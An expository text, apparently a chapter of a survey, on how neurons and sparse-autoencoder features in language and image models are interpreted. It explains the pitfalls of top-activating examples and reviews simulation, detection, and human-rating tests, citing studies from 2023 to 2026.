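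A polysemantic neuron's list may show only one of its meanings, even if another activates it just as strongly. Suppose two triggers produce the same range of activations, but one is 99 times as common as the other. Each place in a list of 16 then has a 99 per cent chance of going to the common trigger. The chance that the rare one doesn't appear at all is

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

Small differences in strength have a similar effect. Suppose two triggers each occur 10,000 times, and their activations follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, but one has an average one standard deviation higher. The weaker trigger will then fill an average of only about 0.4 places in the top 16. The two distributions overlap heavily below the very top, and a random sample of the neuron's activations would contain both triggers in about equal numbers.

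*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) gives an example from ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Images of snow and skiing activate neuron 136 most strongly, while images of dogs and similar animals activate it less. Existing methods use the strongest images to describe a neuron, so their descriptions of neuron 136 included snow but not dogs. Top examples are much less misleading for neuron 140, which responds to birds across its whole activation range, although the kind of bird changes with the activation.

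### Repeated, unusual and missing texts

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) removes repeated snippets so that copies of one text don't fill the list, and keeps up to 12 unique examples per feature. It ignores differences in capitals and spacing when comparing snippets, but it doesn't catch other near-duplicates. If ten local newspapers print the same report with a different town in the first line, all ten versions stay on the list whenever the snippet includes the town's name. Ranking texts by how many n-grams they share with a higher entry on the list would find most of these.

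An unusual text can also mislead by appearing in many neurons' lists. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a Quora question about a line in a Dr. Dre song among the ten strongest inputs of 56 of the 768 neurons. A sentence whose vector lies far from all the others tends to have a large dot product with many directions, whatever they represent. The 1 per cent of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of the places across all the lists. Removing them did not remove the illusion, so unusual sentences are not its main cause. Counting how many lists each text appears in is still an easy check, because a text that activates hundreds of unrelated neurons is weak evidence about any one of them.

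A rare trigger may not occur in the corpus. If it does, it will probably take only a few places in the list of top-activating examples, and only if it activates the neuron strongly enough.

Van der Ben and colleagues used corpora of only 10,000 passages of 32 tokens each. Of the Pythia features they sampled, 258 had at least one example in the Pile but only 215 had one in Wikipedia. When they required exactly ten examples per feature, they lost 51 per cent of the Apertus features.

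Large SAEs need far more text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. In the smallest SAE, which had about a million features, roughly 2 per cent of features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest, which had about 34 million, 65 per cent never fired. As with the dead neurons in OPT, some of these features may just have rare triggers.

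### Readers find patterns in random texts

Even a random set of sentences usually has something in common. Suppose a reader can recognize 20 independent properties, such as a mention of sport or a number, and each occurs in a tenth of all sentences. The chance that at least three of ten random sentences have a given property is about 7 per cent. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 20 properties is

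1 − (1 − 0.07)²⁰ ≈ 77%

The annotators in the BERT experiment were more restrained than this, since both found a pattern in only 14 per cent of the random sets. In another 38 per cent, only one annotator found a pattern. Some annotators also found many more patterns than others, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 per set.

A low threshold is even easier to meet by chance when the list is longer. Geva and colleagues required a pattern to occur in at least three of 25 prefixes. A property that occurs in a tenth of all prefixes would meet that requirement in 46 per cent of random sets of that size.

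The instructions given to a reader can encourage another mistake. The prompt in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, asks a language model to describe each feature in one sentence. If the feature has two unrelated triggers, the model may describe only one or give a vague category that includes both. *NeuronScope* (2026) tries to avoid this by having one model write a description and another split it into independent conditions for activation, which helps only if the original description mentions all the triggers.

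*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that judging units by whether their activating examples are easy to explain assumes that each unit should have one meaning. A unit could be useful to the model in combination with others and still have no simple description of its own.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest inputs?

If nearly all of a neuron's effect on the model came from its strongest inputs, the missing texts would matter much less. Oikarinen and Weng measured this in ResNet-50, an image network, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and comparing the network's predictions with and without it. They treated each channel as a neuron and ranked images by the channel's average activation across all locations in the image.

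For each image x, they calculated an impact I(x), the average of the neuron's effects on accuracy and on prediction error. They then defined Top Impact as the share of the total impact that comes from a fraction β of the images, starting with the highest activations:

TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β / Σ |I(x)| over all images

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β. The results below are averages over all layers for 50,000 images. The last column is the share of the impact divided by the share of images.

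| Strongest images | Share of all images | Share of total impact | Impact per image, compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.522% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.22% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.42% | 3.1 times |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.46% | 1.5 times |

An image among the top 15 had more than eight times the average impact, but the 15 together accounted for about 0.25 per cent of the total. Impact was more concentrated in later layers. The top 100 images accounted for 0.3 per cent of it in the first layer and 2 per cent in the last group of layers.

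The method probably spreads the impact too evenly across images. If a neuron always has an activation of at least 2, setting it to zero disturbs the network on every image, including those where its activation is typical. Replacing the activation with its average would measure only the effect of deviations from that average. The formula also adds up absolute values, so small helpful and harmful changes both add to the total instead of cancelling out.

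We can't transfer the percentages directly to language models either. Many neurons in OPT and most SAE features are exactly zero on nearly all tokens, so setting them to zero there changes nothing. An SAE feature active on 0.3 per cent of tokens would have its entire impact on those tokens. But in 20 million tokens, it would still activate 60,000 times. If the strongest 16 activations each had ten times the average impact, they would account for about 0.27 per cent of the total impact.

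Oikarinen and Weng also showed that weaker activations are useful for describing a neuron. They described each neuron as a weighted combination of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. For ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, predictions from these descriptions left most of the variation unexplained, but their average correlation with the real activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method.

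### Do weak activations matter?

Templeton and colleagues defend the focus on strong activations, arguing that the largest activations affect a model's behaviour most and that very weak ones are not especially meaningful. They report that rounding weak activations to zero can make features more specific without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error.

To measure specificity, another model, Claude 3 Opus, compared each feature's description with about 1,000 texts that activated the feature and scored each text from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). For four features with simple descriptions, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the strong activations all fitted the description well, but weaker ones fitted less well. The bridge feature also fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, and a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on instructions about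 which holes in a mechanical part to use.

The paper offers several explanations for this decline. The model may use a weak activation to represent low confidence or a related idea, or the SAE may have failed to separate two features cleanly. Overlapping directions could also be interfering with each other, or the description could be slightly wrong. If a weak activation comes from interference, we can ignore it when describing the feature, but if the description is wrong, we need the weak activations to correct it.

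Critics read the same results less favourably. According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, the bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity* suggests trusting the descriptions only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, a level that few activations reach. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had themselves warned in *Towards Monosemanticity* that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

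The two sides can both be right, because they count differently. Suppose a feature fires 100 times on the bridge, with an average activation of 5, and 900 times on other text, with an average of 0.5. The bridge accounts for 10 per cent of the firings but 53 per cent of the total activation (500 out of 950). Total activation is closer to the feature's total effect, but nearly half of it still comes from text that the feature's name does not describe.

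Weak activations can also add up across neurons, as they do for the closed gates that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied.

Some researchers now routinely sample the whole activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the model that writes the descriptions up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of the feature's non-zero activations. Such a sample has a good chance of including a second trigger that is common at moderate activations.

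### Are SAE features less misleading than neurons?

Another defence of top examples is that they work better for SAE features than for neurons. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 random features and 50 random MLP neurons from Claude 3 Sonnet and found the neurons much harder to interpret, since they typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They then had Claude 3 Opus describe 100 of each and predict their activations on new text. On average, its predictions were significantly better for the features, which also had higher specificity scores.

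Other evidence suggests a smaller advantage. Ye and colleagues found similar scores for neurons and SAE features in five open models. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that other researchers found interpretable features even in SAEs trained on models with random weights. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) cite a similar finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several tests.

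Single neurons can also have a clear role. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* examines a neuron in layer 23 of Llama-3.1-8B that is described as activating on the word "is" in text about state capitals. By multiplying its activation by a factor between 0 and 2, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of their examples. However, they chose this neuron because it had the largest effect in its group, so the result is weak evidence about typical neurons.

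*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) found both good and bad descriptions of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B. A language model had written the descriptions from texts that activated each feature. Feature 9463 in layer 18, described as mentions of coffee, fired on words for coffee in English, German and Japanese. In a test with sentences at four levels of relevance, the feature's activation increased with each level, but it missed some terms, such as "ristretto" and "crema".

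Feature 30028 in layer 29 had nearly the same description, "references to coffee", but it fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Ronge and colleagues then suppressed the feature while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral. The unmodified model wrote "coffin", while the modified one used other words, such as "casket". The feature therefore seems to represent a piece of spelling, judging by both what activates it and how it affects the model's output.

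Ronge and colleagues found similar mistakes in other features. A feature described as the word "Morocco" also fired on other words containing "mor", and one described as exposure to hazards or influential experiences fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how many descriptions are wrong.

The coffee mistake probably happened because coffee is a much more common subject than coffins. If so, sampling from every quartile might not have prevented it, since most examples in each quartile could still have been about coffee. Ronge and colleagues noticed the problem because they tested the feature on a text that contained both words.

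## How is an interpretation of a neuron tested?

Ronge and colleagues exposed the false "coffee" label by testing it on a sentence about a funeral. Any explanation can be tested this way, because it implies predictions about new texts. If a neuron responds to the names of months, it should fire on "March" in a new text but not on "Monday". The tries that Foote and colleagues built produce such predictions automatically, but a person or another language model has to derive them from an explanation in words.

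### The simulation score

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 not only to write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2 XL but also to test them. GPT-4 received an explanation and a set of texts without their activations, and estimated the neuron's activation on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between these estimates s_i and the real activations a_i:

score = average of (a_i − μ_a)·(s_i − μ_s) / (σ_a·σ_s)

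Here μ_a and μ_s are the means and σ_a and σ_s the standard deviations.

GPT-4's estimates can contain serious errors even when the score is high. Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4 on five tokens, and GPT-4 estimates 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.875, although GPT-4 missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired. Only about 1,700 of the roughly 300,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of their explanations scored poorly, and that the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

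The score also depends on which texts are used. Bills and colleagues used ten per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) recalculated the scores of SAE features on random texts alone. The scores fell significantly, though the features still did better than the baselines. Random texts represent ordinary language more fairly, but a neuron with a rare trigger may not fire on any of them. Its activations then have a standard deviation of zero, so the correlation is undefined.

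### Detection tests

A lot of later work uses a simpler test, called detection. A language model takes the explanation and a set of texts, and predicts for each text whether the neuron activates anywhere in it. The score is usually the share of correct predictions. If half of the texts activate the neuron, random guessing scores about 0.5.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that these scores can be low for ordinary neurons. GPT-4o-mini explained 100 random neurons from their top-activating examples, then used each explanation to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that did not. Average accuracy was 0.565 in a standard model (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 0.61) and 0.866 in a model that silences all but its most active neurons. A standard model as wide as the second one scored 0.667, so most of the improvement came from the silencing rather than the larger number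 of neurons. The explanations were based on top-activating examples, but the ten activating texts also included weaker activations, which probably accounts for some of the standard model's failures.

A detection test covers whole texts, so an explanation can pass it by naming the right topic but the wrong word. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the detection score with a fuzz score and an embedding score. In the fuzz test, the reader sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A high detection score with a low fuzz score suggests that the explanation has the right context but misses the specific tokens. The embedding score, which needs no reader, converts the explanation and the texts into vectors and measures how often an activating text is more similar to the explanation than a non-activating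 text is.

### Explanations that are too broad or too narrow

Suppose a neuron fires on the name of every month, 1,000 times in a corpus of a million tokens, and its 16 strongest activations are all on "December". Here are three possible explanations, with reliability and coverage calculated as for single tokens:

| Explanation | Predicts firing, neuron fires | Predicts firing, neuron silent | Predicts silence, neuron fires | Predicts silence, neuron silent | Reliability | Coverage | Top 16 explained |
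|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "names of months" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 999,000 | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| "words for dates and times" | 1,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 990,000 | 10% | 100% | 16 |
| "the word 'December'" | 100 | 0 | 900 | 999,000 | 100% | 10% | 16 |

All three explanations fit the top examples perfectly. Accuracy on the whole corpus would not distinguish them either, since even the worst is right on 99.1 per cent of tokens, and an explanation that predicts the neuron never fires would be right on 99.9 per cent.

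A test with equal numbers of firings and silent tokens is better, provided we choose both carefully. If we chose ten firings at random from the neuron's whole range, the "December" explanation would get about one of them right, and its accuracy would drop to 55 per cent. The explanation about dates and times would still score over 99 per cent with random silent tokens, because fewer than one in a hundred of them names a date or time. Its accuracy falls to 50 per cent only when the silent tokens are near misses, such as "Tuesday" and "noon".

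### An audit of the best-scored explanations

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, looked for both kinds of error in GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. They randomly sampled 300 neurons from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8, a group that makes up about the top 0.6 per cent of the model's neurons.

To measure reliability, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation and write a sentence containing each one. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent valid, and removed the rest. To measure coverage, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each fitted the explanation.

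Average reliability was 0.64, meaning that the neurons did not fire on about a third of the phrases that should have activated them. Average coverage was 0.50, meaning that about half of their firings were on text that the explanation did not cover. Together, these give an F1 score of 0.56. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, explained as four-digit years, fired on "1959" but not on "2003". The explanations still contained information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero.

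The size of the coverage problem depends on what counts as firing. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. GPT-2's neurons can have many small positive activations, which a correct explanation of a neuron's strong activations may leave out. A higher threshold would probably have improved coverage, but it would have lowered reliability, because fewer of the predicted firings would have counted.

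Within the sample, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify the better explanations. This is partly because all 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. But Huang and colleagues also show how a bad explanation can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" while its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of that explanation is false, but the error affects the simulation score only if "2001" occurs in one of the test texts. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 per cent.

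Some explanations were also too vague to test properly. More than 30 per cent of those that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to". One neuron's explanation is "mentions of pizza and related food items", where "related food items" could mean Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Huang and colleagues conclude that such explanations are useful for forming hypotheses but too risky to base decisions on. They suggest that a formal notation, such as a programming language, might be a better medium than English.

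### Designing a better test

The errors in the audit suggest that the researcher should write down the explanation and decide what activation counts as firing before running the test. Otherwise, it is easy to excuse a failure afterwards by widening the explanation from "months" to "dates".

The test texts should come from a second corpus that wasn't used to write the explanation, preferably one of a different kind. The themes that Bolukbasi and colleagues found for BERT's neurons would have failed this test. We can take equal numbers of texts from the second corpus for each of several bands of activation, including zero, and report the results for each band. An explanation that fits only the highest band may still be worth keeping if it claims to cover only strong activations.

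Near-miss negatives are silent texts that resemble the activating ones. They can come from the corpus, or we can write minimal pairs, which differ in one word or a short phrase. For the months neuron, some useful sentences would be:

| Sentence | Prediction | What the opposite result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "She spoke in May" | fires on "May" | the neuron responds only to some months |
| "She spoke to May" | silent | it responds to the spelling, whatever the meaning |
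| "She spoke in Rome" | silent | it responds to any name after "in" |
| "She spoke on Tuesday" | silent | it responds to dates in general |
| "She spoke in Ramadan" | unclear | the explanation needs to be more exact |

A corpus may contain few sentences as similar as the first two, so writing them saves a long search. But sentences written for a test don't show how often the neuron fires in ordinary text, so they can't replace the corpus.

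The test also needs a random-direction control, like the one in the BERT experiment. We choose random weighted combinations of neurons from the same layer, have the same writer explain each one from its top-activating examples, and score the explanations in the same way. The control matters because random neurons can predict a concept almost as well as neurons chosen for their explanations. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a linear classifier trained on the activations of 16 neurons with similar explanations predicted the concept with an F1 score of 0.73, and one trained on 16 random neurons scored 0.69.

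### Using human raters efficiently

Using human raters makes the test less dependent on language models, but having them judge every input is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that testing one explanation on a full image dataset with three raters per image would cost about $600. They wanted to use a small sample to estimate the correlation between a neuron's activations and the presence of the concept across the whole dataset.

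A random sample usually fails because most concepts are rare. If one image in 1,000 shows a lizard, 100 random images will probably contain no lizards. Importance sampling solves this by selecting informative images more often and then correcting for the uneven selection. An image that is 20 times as likely to be selected as in a random sample gets a weight of 1/20 in the average, so the expected result is the same as for a random sample.

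The most informative images are those that contribute most to the correlation, either because the neuron's activation is unusual and the concept is present, or because one of the two is extreme. Nobody knows in advance which images contain the concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues guessed using SigLIP, an image-and-text model that takes little compute to run. Wrong guesses make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, because human raters still decide whether each image contains the concept.

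Raters also make mistakes, about 13 per cent of the time in this study. When a concept is rare, this error rate can make most of the marks wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard. A single rater would correctly mark about 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others, so 94 per cent of the marked images would have no lizard.

Majority votes only partly solve this. A better method uses Bayes' rule to account for how rare the concept is. If 1 per cent of images contain the concept and three raters make errors independently, two positive votes raise the probability that an image contains it to only about 6 per cent, while three raise it to 75 per cent. In the final version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues report that importance sampling reduced the number of inputs by a factor of about 13 and the Bayesian method reduced the ratings per input by a factor of about 3, which together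 cut costs by a factor of about 40.

The experiments used image networks, but the method could also work for text, with a small language model making the initial guesses. Untrained raters may find long or technical texts harder to judge than photographs, and the error rate would then be higher than 13 per cent.

### Does the neuron do what its inputs suggest?

An explanation can predict every firing correctly without showing how the neuron affects the model. Huang and colleagues tested this effect by running the model on "The year after 2023 is" while giving the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001.

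They tried this on tasks such as unit conversion, verb tense and naming capitals, mostly with sets of neurons. One set contained the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept, another contained random neurons, and a third contained neurons whose activations were high on the relevant tokens and low on others. On most tasks, the first set had no more effect than the random one. The third had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer in the expected way.

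A neuron can fail the swapping test even when its explanation is correct. For example, a neuron that has exactly the same activation on every year fits the explanation "years" perfectly, but moving its activation from one year to another changes nothing. The comparison between sets of neurons is stronger evidence against the explanations, because some neurons did affect the answers and the explanations were little help in finding them.

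*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) proposes describing a neuron's effects separately from what activates it, using two methods. VocabProj uses the unembedding to list the tokens that w_out promotes and suppresses most. TokenChange sets the neuron's activation to a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the next tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a description from either list. Both methods take much less compute than searching a corpus.

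They tested descriptions of SAE features and MLP neurons in two ways:

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation.
- For the output test, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued short prompts, a procedure known as steering. They did the same with two random features. A language model then chose which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

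Descriptions based on top-activating examples usually did better on the input test, and output-centred descriptions did better on the output test, with differences of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. The exception was the method Choi and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which selects the best of several explanations and came first on the input test. Features in MLP layers were harder to test by steering, with success rates of about 45 to 50 per cent, compared with about 66 per cent for features in the residual stream.

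One feature activates on text about competition in business, and steering it makes the model write about war. Its likely role is to promote "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the input description nor the output description suggests alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features that had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41 cases. In 23 they complemented each other, as in the war example, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input one. The remaining 13 had no clear relationship.

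Neither test is strict. A meaningless description could pass the input test about half the time, since one of the two sets of sentences will usually have a higher average activation. Steering can also push an activation well above its normal level, where its effects may differ from those in ordinary text. The researchers limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that changed the model's predictions by a fixed amount.

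The output descriptions also helped find inputs that activate features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B that had never fired on the texts used by Neuronpedia. For each feature, they ran 150 sentences based on the output descriptions and 1,450 random combinations of the listed tokens. They found an activating input for 62 per cent of the features in the residual stream and 9.1 per cent of those in MLP layers. In most successful cases, the input was only the opening marker and one token. The features that fired are therefore not truly dead, but firing on such artificial inputs doesn't show what they do in real text. Running 1,600 random inputs per feature for comparison would show how much the descriptions contributed.

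### Several explanations for one neuron

An explanation of a polysemantic neuron often fails a test because it covers only one of the neuron's triggers. *NeuronScope* therefore tests each trigger separately. It splits a rough explanation into single conditions, groups similar conditions into clusters, and writes an explanation for each cluster. A language model then revises each explanation in response to its score, for about five rounds.

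The tests covered four layers in each of three models. The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

These figures show that revising explanations helps, but the main comparison, between NeuronScope and the same method without revision, doesn't measure the benefit of splitting the explanation. The number of concepts also depends on how finely the method divides them, so "Monday" and "weekend" might count as one concept or two. Because the revising model receives the score after every round, it can adapt the explanation to the texts used for scoring. A final score on fresh texts would rule this out.

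### One explanation for many neurons

The opposite problem occurs when the same explanation fits many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features in 18 places in the two models.

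Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. On average, a label provides 6.65 bits and leaves 2.85, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven features. The experts' notes sometimes contain the missing details, for example that a "plural nouns" feature fires mainly in scientific contexts.

A detection test can't show whether an explanation distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because it only compares texts on which the feature fires with texts on which it doesn't. McCann proposes a discrimination score to test this. For each feature, the researcher finds others that fire on many of the same texts. A language model then reads the explanation and two texts, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only its neighbour, and decides which text fits the explanation better. If both features fire on plural nouns, the explanation "plural nouns"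 would score about 0.5, however well it predicts each feature separately.

The 82 per cent figure probably overstates how often random features share a label, because many of the labelled features concern grammatical number. McCann notes that the Gemma features come from one conceptual area. Counting identical labels also misses labels that mean the same thing, such as "plural nouns" and "nouns in the plural". But shared labels matter when someone chooses a feature for steering by its label, because features with the same label can have different effects.

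Kim and colleagues found a related case in Gemma-2-9B. One SAE feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activates a second feature. The explanation "references to 'state'" is accurate for the second feature. An explanation such as "words beginning with 'sta'" would leave out the first feature's arbitrary exception, which can be found only by comparing the two features.

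### Can scores replace human judgement?

This pair was found using DECODE, a system that helps researchers check automatic explanations by hand. Three language models wrote explanations for each of 16,384 features from one SAE, and three experts sorted the features into five categories. The categories were well-explained features, features whose explanations missed a pattern in the wording, features whose explanations missed the context, features with no coherent pattern, and pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily.

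Each expert assigned fewer than 170 labels by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the remaining features. The resulting labels classed 45 to 51 per cent of the features as well explained and 43 to 46 per cent as having no coherent pattern. Better explanations would therefore probably not fix most of the failures, because most of the failed features had no consistent pattern to explain.

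Kim and colleagues then compared the experts with a procedure that sorted features by their scores alone. Their reference set was 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand and one author had relabelled with help from a language model. The procedure identified only 10 per cent of the features without a coherent pattern and classified 58 per cent of those features as well explained. The experts identified between 67 and 87 per cent of them.

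Across all five categories, the scores had an average F1 of 0.36, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for individual experts and 0.62 for the three combined. The individual results are low mainly because of the labels that the classifier added, which reached only 0.23 to 0.29, while the experts' own labels reached 0.60 to 0.65. Combining the experts helped mostly because it replaced the classifier's labels with human ones.

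The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the scores. The procedure used DECODE's default threshold, which accepts an explanation if its average score is at least 0.35, even though guessing gives 0.5. A stricter threshold would have rejected more features without a coherent pattern, but it might also have rejected some good explanations. The author who assigned the reference labels also helped define the categories, so the labels are not an independent ground truth. The experts made little use of the scores when judging features.

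### What random baselines undermine

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and had a language model explain the features. In many settings, these explanations scored about as well on the usual tests as explanations of features from the trained models.

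*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied the SAE instead of the language model, comparing ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stayed fixed at random values. The partly frozen versions matched the ordinary SAEs on interpretability scores, according to McCann's summary.

Because of the result from Heap and colleagues, a high average score does not show that an SAE has found something the language model learned. The result with random SAE weights means that a high score also doesn't show that the SAE needed to learn its directions. The language model in that experiment was fully trained, so the result doesn't suggest that the model itself lacks structure. There are other reasons to doubt that SAE features are unique. In GPT-2, for example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match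 in a second training run.

The individual explanations can be true despite both results. Even in a model with random weights, each token has its own embedding, so some directions will respond much more strongly to "Tuesday" than to other words. An SAE can find such a direction, and the explanation "the word 'Tuesday'" will correctly predict its activations. But that explanation describes the text and the random embeddings, not anything the model has learned.

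A detection test can still separate units that have a simple explanation from units that do not, since the neurons of the standard model in *Sparse Transformer* scored barely above chance. Heap and colleagues recommend running random baselines routinely and measuring how abstract the features are. The multilingual coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found would be hard to explain in a model with entirely random weights, because nothing in such a model would connect a word with its translations.
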